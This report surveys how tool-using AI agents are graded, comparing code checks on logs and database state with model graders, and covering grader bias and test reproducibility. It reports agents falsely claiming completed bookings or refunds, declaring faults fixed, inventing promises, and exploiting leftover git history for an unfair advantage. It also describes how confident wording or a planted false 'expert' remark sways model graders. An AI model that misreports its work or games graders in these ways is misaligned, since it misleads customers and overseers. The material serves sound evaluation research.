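# Grading tool-using AI agents by milestones checked against tool logs and state changes

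## Tool-using agents, their records and two ways to grade them

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads their results and chooses its next step in a loop until it stops. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that searches a timetable or writes to a customer database. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The model only produces the request. The software around it, called the harness, prompts the model, executes the calls, returns the results and records everything. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, therefore treat an agent as a backbone model plus a harness, so a test score describes the pair and not the model alone.

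Anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know how often it does its job, and reading the records by hand is slow. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts spent a total of 89 hours reviewing 496 tasks that tool-using agents had attempted, or nearly eleven minutes a task. The two main ways to automate grading are to have a fixed program search the records for required events and to have a second language model read the records and give a verdict.

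### What a run leaves behind

The running example in this report comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A flight-booking agent finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked", but it has done its job only if the reservation exists in the database.

Suppose a customer asks for the 9:40 flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 May. (In tests, a language model often plays the customer and is called a simulated user.) The agent calls a search tool with the two cities and the date, and gets a list of flights. It calls a booking tool with a flight number, a name and a payment card, and gets a confirmation code. Then it writes its closing message. The whole attempt, from first message to last, is a run, which papers also call a trial or a trajectory.

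The run leaves messages, a log and a changed state. The messages are the conversation. The log is the test software's record of each call it executed, with its arguments and result. The state is the contents of the databases, files and settings that tools can read or change. For example, a successful booking adds one row to the reservations table.

The agent can write anything in a message, but it has less control over the log and the state. In the log, it determines the name and arguments of a call but not the result, and it can change the state only through calls that the harness executes. This limited control is the main reason to grade from the log and the state, and it lasts only as long as the agent has no other way to alter them.

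### Call, outcome and claim

We can ask whether the agent in the booking run called the right tools with the right arguments, whether the reservation was made, and whether the closing message is true. A single pass-or-fail score can fail to separate these questions. Four possible runs of the same task show how the answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

| What happens in the run | Right calls? | Reservation exists? | Message true? |
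|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the flight and reports the booking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The booking tool returns an error and the agent reports a booking | Yes | No | No |
| The booking tool returns an error and the agent reports the error | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent skips an identity check that the airline requires, books the flight and reports the booking | No | Yes | Yes |

A grader that checks only whether the reservation exists gives the invented booking and the honest error report the same mark. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) criticizes many tool-use benchmarks for scoring made-up results and truthful reports of failure the same whenever both leave the answer wrong.

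An agent can also make the right call without achieving the outcome. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took twelve tasks that require a change of state and made the key operation return an ambiguous status. The operation had taken effect in one version but not in the other, and the agent could not tell which from the reply. Across fifteen models, agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 when it had not. With ordinary replies, they completed 70 of 180. The ambiguous reply came up in 310 runs, and in 235 of those the agent neither successfully looked up the relevant state nor successfully retried the operation. The breakdown is exploratory, but the gap between the two versions is wide, and a check for the first call alone would have missed it.

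Agents falsely claim to have completed actions often enough to matter. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages. In 616 of them, or 36%, the agent said it had completed the action. For example, an airline agent reported an updated reservation and a $686 refund, but neither appeared in the database. Such claims occurred in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the state. Most of the 9,876 total runs succeeded, so false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs. Advani also treats the benchmark's verdict as correct, so any run that the benchmark failed by mistake could be counted as a false claim.

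An agent can also make a false claim after checking its work. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair faulty systems, includes a stress test in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write succeeded in the short interval before the fault came back. The code that checked outcomes correctly marked all 11 runs as failures, even though the agent had evidence for its claim. The experiment used one agent configuration and a rigged task, so it reveals little about how often agents make this error.

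Zhu and colleagues score goal completion, process constraints and reported evidence separately, using the final state and the event log. Vaghasiya and colleagues also want to split the single verdict into verdicts on tool invocation, task completion and outcome verification.

### Code checks and model graders

A milestone is an event or condition that must appear in the log or the state for the task to count as advanced or done. For the booking, one milestone might be an executed call to the booking tool with the right flight number, and another might be a row in the reservations table under the customer's name. A forbidden event is one that must not occur in the run, such as a second charge to the same card. A code check is a fixed program that looks for milestones and forbidden events and always returns the same verdict for the same log and state. A model grader, which papers call LLM-as-a-judge,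 is a language model that reads material from a run and returns a score or verdict. Both code checks and model graders can award partial credit, a score between zero and one for a run that met some of the requirements.

Both can also be wrong. A false fail is a failing mark for a run that did the task, and a false pass is a passing mark for a run that didn't. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a mark is false. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the benchmark τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better solution, but the benchmark marked the run as a fail. That is a false fail if the standard is the customer's interest, but this is less clear if the standard is the airline's interest.

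A code check reads only the fields its author named. The tester chooses what a model grader reads, and that choice affects its accuracy a good deal. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compares model graders with different access to the evidence, using F1, a measure from zero to one that combines precision (the share of the grader's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). A grader given only the agent's response never scored above 0.70 with any of eight language models. A grader named Sauron, which fetches just the evidence each criterion needs, reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97 with the strongest of those models.

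This complicates comparisons between code checks and model graders. In *OpenComputer* (2026), human annotators judged 120 runs of agents that operate ordinary software. Using the same checklist, code checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs and a model grader matched it on 95. But the code read the exact state of the application, while the model grader worked from the agent's action trace and a selection of screenshots. Some of the 18-run difference probably comes from this poorer evidence, so the difference would probably shrink if the model grader could query the application too. Unlike any model grader, a code check has a complete rule, fixed in advance, for turning evidence into a verdict.

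The main expense is writing that rule, which requires building the environment, wording each task so that its correct result is unambiguous, and expressing that result as a program. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe their customer-service benchmark, *τ-bench*, as trading slow annotation for fast scoring. Anthropic notes that automated tests also need upkeep because they go out of date as the product and the model change. Running the checks costs almost nothing. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) puts an executed check at microseconds and a model grader at seconds plus tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Advani measured about four seconds for one grader call.

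A model grader is quicker to set up, but a tester still has to write its instructions and compare its verdicts with those of human experts before relying on them. The grader also costs money on every run, which Yehudai and colleagues say current evaluation frameworks overlook. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the simulated user and the model grader together cost an average of $94 per 160 runs, or $0.59 a run. The grader used about 90,000 tokens per run. The simulated user used nearly three times as many, and it would still use them if code checks replaced the grader.

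Some requirements are hard to write as code, so the choice between code and a model can't be made on price alone. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, so a model call for that is wasteful. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, and a program that only searched for the mention of a conflict would pass every disclosure that mentioned one, whether or not it was material.

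### From dialogue tracking to milestones

Automatic scoring of task-oriented conversation is older than language-model agents. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition in which programs estimated, turn by turn, what a user wanted, such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town, and the organisers scored the estimates against labels. The first round used 15,000 recorded dialogues between Pittsburgh bus passengers and telephone information systems, so the competing programs could not affect the conversations. Once language models could call functions, early benchmarks checked whether a single call matched the function and arguments of a reference call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) started out this way. *LOGIGEN* (2026) objects that this reduces the agent to a translator from sentences into tool syntax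 and leaves out decisions, such as what to do with an urgent request that conflicts with a no-refunds policy.

In 2024 τ-bench moved the test to the end of the run by comparing the final database with a goal state, which left the agent free to choose its route. Later that year *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) added milestones within the run and forbidden events, called minefields. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the same environment to tasks with images. Its main success rate comes from a model grader that reads the conversation and the tool calls, and a second score, which gives partial credit, comes from a program that compares the state before and after the run. The model grader agreed with the majority of three human experts on 86 of 100 runs.

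### Three claims to test

The arguments for milestone checks are that they are repeatable, verify the agent's actions and are unaffected by style. Each of these properties is easier to establish for a single check than for a whole test.

Anthropic lists reproducibility as a strength of code graders and non-determinism as a weakness of model graders. By definition, a code check gives the same result each time it runs on the same saved log and state. But a benchmark score comes from fresh runs, in which the agent and the simulated user may both behave differently, so how much the score varies has to be measured.

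Verifying actions means crediting an agent only for what it did, not for what it claims. Vaghasiya and colleagues designed their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so that no message can make up for a required state change that is missing. This stops an agent from passing by claiming work it didn't do, but the milestones may still leave out something that matters. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit consent, against policy, and still pass. Vaghasiya and colleagues also warn that a rigid check can wrongly reject a run that did the job in an unexpected way.

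When a program grades an agent by looking up a reservation, the style of the agent's messages doesn't affect the grade. Style can affect the grade when the check has to establish what the agent told the user. In one retail task, τ-bench searches the agent's replies for the string "54.04", so an agent that gave the correct amount in words would fail.

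## How wording sways a model grader, and what a code check ignores

The agent under test writes much of the text that a model grader reads, so it can get marks for work it didn't do if it writes well, or miss marks it earned if it writes poorly. Studies of chat answers from 2023 and 2024 found that model graders tended to favor answers that were longer, appeared in a particular position or were written by the grading model. Newer models still show some, but not all, of these biases.

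### Length, order, tone and self-preference

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had two models from 2024 and five from 2026 judge the same pairs of answers, in which one answer was better according to the dataset. They then changed something that should not matter, such as the order of the two answers, and asked again. A grader may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the alteration. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed about 7 verdicts in 100 when the answers swapped places and about 4 in 100 on repetition, so order accounts for about 3. The table gives the results on this measure.

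| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

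When a model grader compares two runs, the order in which it sees them now has almost no effect on its judgment. Order was never a problem for graders that mark one run at a time.

The evidence on length is less settled. When this test padded an answer by repeating its content in more words, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answer, while the 2026 models marked it down. Marking down padding does harm only when the padded answer is the better one. Other tests find a preference for length. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), graders that read images as well as text were more sensitive to wordiness than to order, and some strongly favoured the wordier answer. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a preference for longer responses of 17.3% among models and 12.9% among human judges. Longer responses may contain more useful content, so the gap between models and people is better evidence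 of bias than the 17.3% alone.

Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, its share of the verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points across the five 2026 models. Rewriting the worse answer in the same way changed its share by at most 4 points. Some of the drop may reflect sound judgment, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check them. The citation results raise a similar doubt, since a grader has good reason to distrust a source that does not exist. The four tones also do not include the brisk confidence typical of an agent's closing message.

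Lukassen and colleagues cite an older study by Chen and colleagues, from 2024, in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both model and human graders.

Graders also favour text from their own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each model gave its own medical answers with the average rank other models gave them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by 1.22 places overall, and the preference persisted with and without a grading rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same bias even on criteria that a program could verify. When an output failed a criterion, a model could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly mark it as satisfied if the output came from itself or its own model family. A program checking the same criterion gives the same result whichever model wrote the output.

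### Confident claims in agent runs

Advani tested five model graders on the false claims of success described earlier and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a grader rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1. The best of the five scored 0.64. They were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

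Advani attributes this to the graders taking confident language as evidence of completion. Graders scored runs whose closing messages claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 more favourably than runs whose messages admitted failure, whatever the true outcome. These runs may have differed in more than their wording. A preliminary test isolated the wording better by rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise shows that a model grader's verdict can change when only the agent's stated reasoning changes.

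Confident wording is only part of the problem, because removing it helped little. Without the closing message, four of Advani's five graders improved, but none got above 0.64. With all of the agent's prose removed, three improved and two got worse. The graders also did badly on coding-agent runs that contained only a sequence of calls and no closing prose. The best result there was 0.54, on the slightly different task of telling false claims from honest reports of failure. Advani found that the graders treated long, complex sequences as a sign of success even when no call had changed anything, so a long log can apparently bias a model grader much as a long answer can.

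Giving the grader tools of its own does not prevent this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four model graders that could read the whole run, query databases, inspect files and run code. The study added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the grader and the dataset, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the grader had otherwise got right. In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the false sentence, but the false sentence lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.70 and the run failed. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude graders, the grader also investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

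Forceful wording made the effect larger, but even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run changed about one correct verdict in ten. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. Brown and colleagues mostly put these remarks where a tester's instructions would go. When they put one in the middle of the run, as if the agent had written it, the effect was about half as large. So an agent's own claims can probably sway a grader that has all the evidence, though less than a careless note from the tester can.

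### Damaging a correct run on purpose

Measuring a grader's errors requires runs whose correct verdict is certain, and human labels are slow to collect. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids the need for human labels by using a program to make good answers worse. The program drops or shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names or appends repeated sentences. The grader then compares the original with the damaged version, shown in both orders, and picks the better one. The correct choice is always the original, because the other version is a damaged copy of it. Appending repeated sentences tests for length bias, because it makes the worse answer longer.

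For agent runs, KC defines nine kinds of damage:

- change the value of an argument
- replace a tool's name with another tool from the run
- insert a call to a tool that does not exist
- remove a required argument
- add a meaningless argument
- delete an intermediate step
- alter the result that a tool returned
- cut the run off at its midpoint
- append redundant steps, so that the worse run is longer

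The grader can see the calls and results with or without the agent's thoughts, so a tester could measure how much the thoughts change the verdicts. The labels are reliable only if each change does harm, but deleting a step the agent never needed, for instance, might improve the run.

KC publishes no scores for agent runs. The published results cover text answers in four languages, with ten originals per language and one small grader, Qwen2.5-7B. In English it chose the original 81.5% of the time and gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of pairs. It preferred the padded version 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. KC combines these measures into one reliability score:

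R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |order bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

v is the share of padded answers that the grader preferred. The last factor stays at 1 until v passes one half, so the combined score included no penalty for length bias in any of the four languages, even Hindi, where v was 25%. A tester concerned about length bias would need to look at v itself.

Two other studies did put faults into agent runs and publish the results. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a scripted agent at a simulated support desk to produce 100 correct runs and 300 runs with a single fault each. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged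 the matching correct runs just as often because their text was identical, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

That model did much worse on faults in the reply itself. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", to an otherwise correct reply. The promise came in four wordings. The step-checking grader caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Even with the whole log, which contained no trace of any cancelled subscription, whether the grader caught a false promise depended on the wording.

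Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, damaged single steps in runs by real research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The best grader, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original above the damaged version in 54.5% of 132 pairs with damaged tool use. Equal scores counted as misses, and a grader that gave every run the same mark would have scored zero, so this result is somewhat further from guessing than it looks. It is still far below Mohammadi's result, but Mohammadi's grader had a written procedure to check against, while a research task has no single correct sequence of steps. Narrowing the task helped. On damaged reasoning steps, GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% when it marked the whole run and 55.7% when it marked steps separately. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which has 3,808 tool-calling workflows, graders of every size reached no more than 77% to 82% accuracy on hard queries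 when they had no correct answer to compare with.

### A fluent answer and an unopened page

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a case in which a code check and two model graders reached opposite conclusions. GroundEval is a program that scores both an agent's answer and its evidence path, meaning what the agent searched and opened before answering. It works from a human-reviewed specification of what the agent had to check and which documents it was allowed to use.

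The task took place in a simulated company with nine systems, including Slack, email and a shared wiki called Confluence. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to determine whether someone had created a Confluence page involving an employee named Jamie on 2 March 2026 and, if not, which step in the process had been missed. The page existed under the label CONF-PROD-002, and the specification listed it among eleven places to look. The agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page, citing a Zoom meeting and a different Confluence page.

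The program scored the answer 0 because the agent submitted "false" when the correct answer, according to the event log, was "true". It scored the evidence path 0.273. For questions about whether something is absent, the answer counts for 0.3 of the total and the path for 0.7, so the overall score was 0.191. The two model graders, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same answer 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

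Both model graders were given the question and the agent's prose, but not the log, the correct answer or the list of places to look, all of which the code check had. The model graders could not check whether the agent had done the search it described, so their scores measure how plausible the answer sounded. The gap between 0.85 and 0 therefore comes mostly from a difference in evidence, which also complicated the comparison in *OpenComputer*.

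Flynt did not test whether the log would have changed the model graders' scores. It would have shown that the agent never opened CONF-PROD-002, but a grader would also have needed evidence that the page existed, such as its title in a list of search results. A grader given the correct answer would probably have failed the run even without the log, since the agent's answer contradicted it. Other studies suggest that the log helps. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a model grader that could see the tool calls generally caught false claims of completion. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, and the grader marked the requirement as unmet because the call contained no attachment. *AgentLTL* (2026) notes that a grader without the log can rely only on its model's existing knowledge of the subject. But Mohammadi's invented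 promises show that a grader with the log may still miss a false sentence.

Flynt writes that judge-based evaluation cannot, by construction, detect this kind of failure. That is true of any grader, whether a model or a program, that is given only the answer. The stronger reason to read the log is that answers alone are weak evidence of work. On questions about absence, the same model scored 0.487 for its answers with no tools or documents and 0.359 with tools. A yes-or-no guess is right about half the time, and only the log can show whether a correct answer came from a guess or a search. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) also found that model graders working from a reference text ranked models differently from a validator that read the log.

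### Why style does not reach a code check

A run has messages *m*, a log *l* and a final state *s*. A code check that reads only the log and the final state computes a function *f*(*l*, *s*), so two runs with the same log and final state get the same score, whatever their messages contain.

Suppose two agents book the 9:40 flight to Chicago with identical tool calls. One ends with "Done." and the other with three warm paragraphs. A code check for the booking call and the new row in the reservations table gives both the same score. An agent that writes three warm paragraphs without booking anything fails the check.

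This property is different from repeatability, since a model grader could be as repeatable as a code check and still score the warm paragraphs higher every time. Style has no effect on the code check because its inputs don't include the agent's messages. A model grader is likewise unaffected by differences in material it doesn't receive. Mohammadi's reply-only grader received identical text for a faulty run and its correct counterpart in 151 pairs, and it gave identical verdicts within every pair. Withholding the agent's prose from a model grader can therefore limit the influence of style, although in Advani's test it did little for accuracy.

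By the same logic, a program that does read prose has no protection against wording. Advani sorted closing messages with two fixed sets of text patterns, which looked for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". This method gives the same result every time it is run on the same message, but that result depends entirely on wording. On a sample of 200 messages, the patterns agreed with human labels 91.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5. But they left about a fifth of the failed runs unclassified, because the message matched both sets of patterns or neither.

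A code check that ignores the agent's messages also misses false statements in them. Mohammadi's rule checker, which did not read replies, caught none of the 50 invented promises. A customer who reads that the airline has cancelled a subscription may act on that claim, so a test that has to cover such promises needs a separate check of the agent's messages.

### How wording gets back in

The argument assumes that two runs differ only in their messages, but an agent's wording can also end up in the log, the state or the simulated user's next reply.

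Some tool-call arguments are free text. A booking call contains codes and dates, but a call that sends an email contains the whole email, so the log includes the agent's prose. Whether that prose affects the score depends on which fields the check reads. In the missing handbook case, a check of the attachment field would fail the run however the email was worded, but a check that searched the body for the word "handbook" would pass it. State checks can also read prose. If a tool saves the agent's note to a customer record, a comparison of the whole database includes that note.

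Search queries are also free text, but their wording changes what the agent finds. In another of Flynt's cases, the agent searched for "contact summary", found nothing and wrongly concluded that two events had no causal link. It had already opened a ticket that listed the connecting message, but it did not follow the reference. A check that marks this run down penalizes the agent for work it failed to do, even though a better-worded query might have rescued the run.

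Checks on the final answer often look for required words, as τ-bench does with "54.04". Flynt's program also checks whether the agent's explanation names a cause from a set vocabulary. The vocabulary includes alternative names, but an agent that describes the right cause in an unlisted phrase still loses credit.

Strict formats cause similar trouble. In an earlier benchmark that Flynt describes, models given loosely worded instructions identified the right security incident, victim and method but left out fields that the scoring program needed. A model grader might have passed those answers. Flynt defends failing them because a downstream system could not have used them either. This is convincing when the output goes to another program and the task specifies the format, but if a person will read the answer, rejecting it for missing fields is a false fail.

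An agent's wording can also affect the result of a code check indirectly, by changing how a simulated user responds. Suppose one agent asks politely for the customer's card number and another asks curtly. The simulated customer gives the number to the first agent, which makes the booking, but ends the conversation with the second, which can't. The code check marks both runs correctly, even though the agents' manner decided the result. Advani's telecom tasks may show a related effect. False claims were rare in those tasks, and the simulated user could check the state, so it could object if nothing had changed and give the agent another chance. Advani offers independent checking as an explanation only tentatively, as a hypothesis, because just one domain allowed it and that domain contained only 15 false claims.

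If real customers would react in the same way, the effect of the agent's manner belongs in the score, because dealing with customers is part of the job. If the simulated user is more easily offended or charmed than real people are, the score partly measures a quirk of the model playing the user. To check for this, a tester can run the same agent many times with two instructions that differ only in tone, then repeat the comparison with a different model as the user. If a gap in pass rates appears with one simulated user but not the other, it probably comes from the simulated user.

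## Making the test environment and its scores repeatable

An agent's result on the same task can change between runs because of the agent's sampling, the simulated user, the tools and their data, the harness or the grader. A code check removes only variation from the grader, so a tester still has to control or measure the rest.

### Variation from the agent and the simulated user

Setting a language model's temperature to 0 does not make an agent's scores repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token from a set of likely ones. At 0 the model should always pick the likeliest token and so repeat itself exactly, but rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can occasionally change a token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues in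 which unit tests check each fix. Twelve configurations each went through the whole set ten times, and the gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one agent still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%.

A single different token can change whether an agent solves a task. In two attempts at the same issue at temperature 0, an agent wrote 93 identical tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the issue. The unit tests correctly failed the first run and passed the second.

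The simulated user also adds variation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages only three runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Simulated users also break their own instructions, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) found in nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench-style tasks.

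*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, gives the simulated caller a decision tree that settles its choices in advance. A model then checks whether the caller kept to its goal, and the harness repeats any conversation that fails this check, as 12.0% did. This probably makes the scores fairer, but it means a model decides which runs count, even when code checks whether the agent did the task.

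A consistent simulated user may still be a poor stand-in for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understated an agent's success on some tasks and overstated it on others. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five. Some of the understatement is probably chance, since an agent with a 20% success rate fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

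### What UniACE found about the harness and the data

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven existing benchmarks onto one shared harness. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its prompts, memory format and tool-call format. Individual scores differed greatly from the originals, but they were not higher or lower overall.

| Benchmark tasks | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
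|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The two models swapped ranks on the τ-bench retail tasks. The gaps are far larger than the few points that separate identical runs, so sampling can't explain them. After reading the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo had often failed to produce the text format that AgentBench's original harness expected, and that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed or garbled its calls in the new harness. They changed several parts of the harness at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each part mattered.

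Even a small part of the test environment, such as the parser, can change an agent's score. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool call with a stray comma, which a strict parser rejects and a lenient one executes. A code check that reads the log would then correctly fail the run with the strict parser and pass the other, although the model wrote the same call in both.

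UniACE also tested how the source of web data affects scores. Agents answered research questions with the same harness, once with live web access and once with saved pages, and they scored higher with saved pages in all four comparisons. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 24.5% to 59.0% on BFCL's web-search tasks, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 30.6% to 68.3% on the research tasks of MultiAgentBench. The other two gains were about 7 points each. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the crawler, and others returned mostly advertisements.

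But the saved pages also made the task easier. Zhu and colleagues had collected them from each benchmark's official reference sources and checked them by hand, so the agent searched a small, clean collection that was likely to contain the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took in about 17,000 tokens per task with saved pages and 127,000 with live ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap to an unstable web. A tester can use saved pages to compare agents fairly, but not to measure how well an agent copes with the live web.

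### Six steps and their costs

The table applies the usual precautions to the test in which an agent books the 9:40 flight to Chicago on 12 May.

| Step | In the booking test | Cost in realism | Cost in engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the state before each run | Restore the same flights, customers and reservations | Hides faults that build up over weeks of use | A snapshot, a restore script and a check that the restore worked |
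| Freeze the clock and the data | Set the date to 1 May in every run | No changing fares or schedules | Every tool must read the test clock |
| Replace live services | Use a simulated airline system | Fewer outages and odd replies | Building the replacement and keeping it up to date |
| Isolate parallel runs | Give each run its own database and memory | No two customers compete for the last seat | More computing power and separate accounts |
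| Fix versions | Record the exact model, prompts, tools, simulated user and checks | The product may move on while the test stays still | Storage, and new baseline runs after every update |
| Protect the log | Have the harness write it outside the agent's reach | Almost none | Every call must pass through the harness |

Resetting the environment between runs can fail if a write from the previous run hasn't finished. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, showed this by replaying fixed tool calls without a model, so that only the test setup could change the result. Run A asked a service to write a value. The service acknowledged the request at once but applied the write up to a quarter of a second later, after run B had set its own starting value. When the two runs shared the service's state, A's write changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, including every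 pair with a delay. Giving each run separate storage prevented this in all pairs, as did waiting for A's write to finish, then restoring and checking the starting value before B began.

The delay also affected A's own score. A check made as soon as the run stopped recorded 50 successes in 200, while a check that waited for the write recorded all 200. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. Still, six of the ten public benchmarks they reviewed did not document what happens to unfinished operations before scoring. The problem doesn't arise in τ-bench or ToolSandbox, where each tool finishes changing the state before it returns.

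Data left over from earlier runs can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous attempts.

Replacing live services takes the most work. *StableToolBench* (2024) uses a server that first looks for a saved response to the same call with the same arguments. If there is none, the server calls the real service, and if that is unavailable, it uses a language model to make up a response. It saves the result for next time. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real services.

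Saved responses work well for fixed information, such as last year's timetable, but not when a tool changes the state. Suppose the agent lists a customer's reservations, books a flight and lists the reservations again. Both list calls have the same arguments, so a simple store of saved responses would return the old list and the booking would seem to have failed. A booking test therefore needs a simulator with a working database. A language model that invents responses could keep track of the booking, but it might make mistakes and would add another source of variation.

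A clean environment can also favour the wrong system. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of a controller, the component that chooses an agent's actions, on web tasks under clean replay and under live conditions with added stress. The order of the variants reversed between the two conditions in all 12 comparisons. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept the loss of realism and liken a controlled test to a written exam, which doesn't cover everything a job involves. That is a good defence of using frozen tests to compare models, but a tester deciding whether to release an agent would also want a smaller set of live runs.

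Isolation has to cover memory and processor time as well as data. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. With the strictest limits, the system killed any run that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. Without limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

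Only part of that gain came from avoiding crashes. Raising resources to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate. Raising them further increased success by almost 4 points because the agent could now install large packages and use other methods that need a lot of memory, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed minimum of resources and a higher cut-off, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes in use but close enough that scores at the two settings are about the same. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

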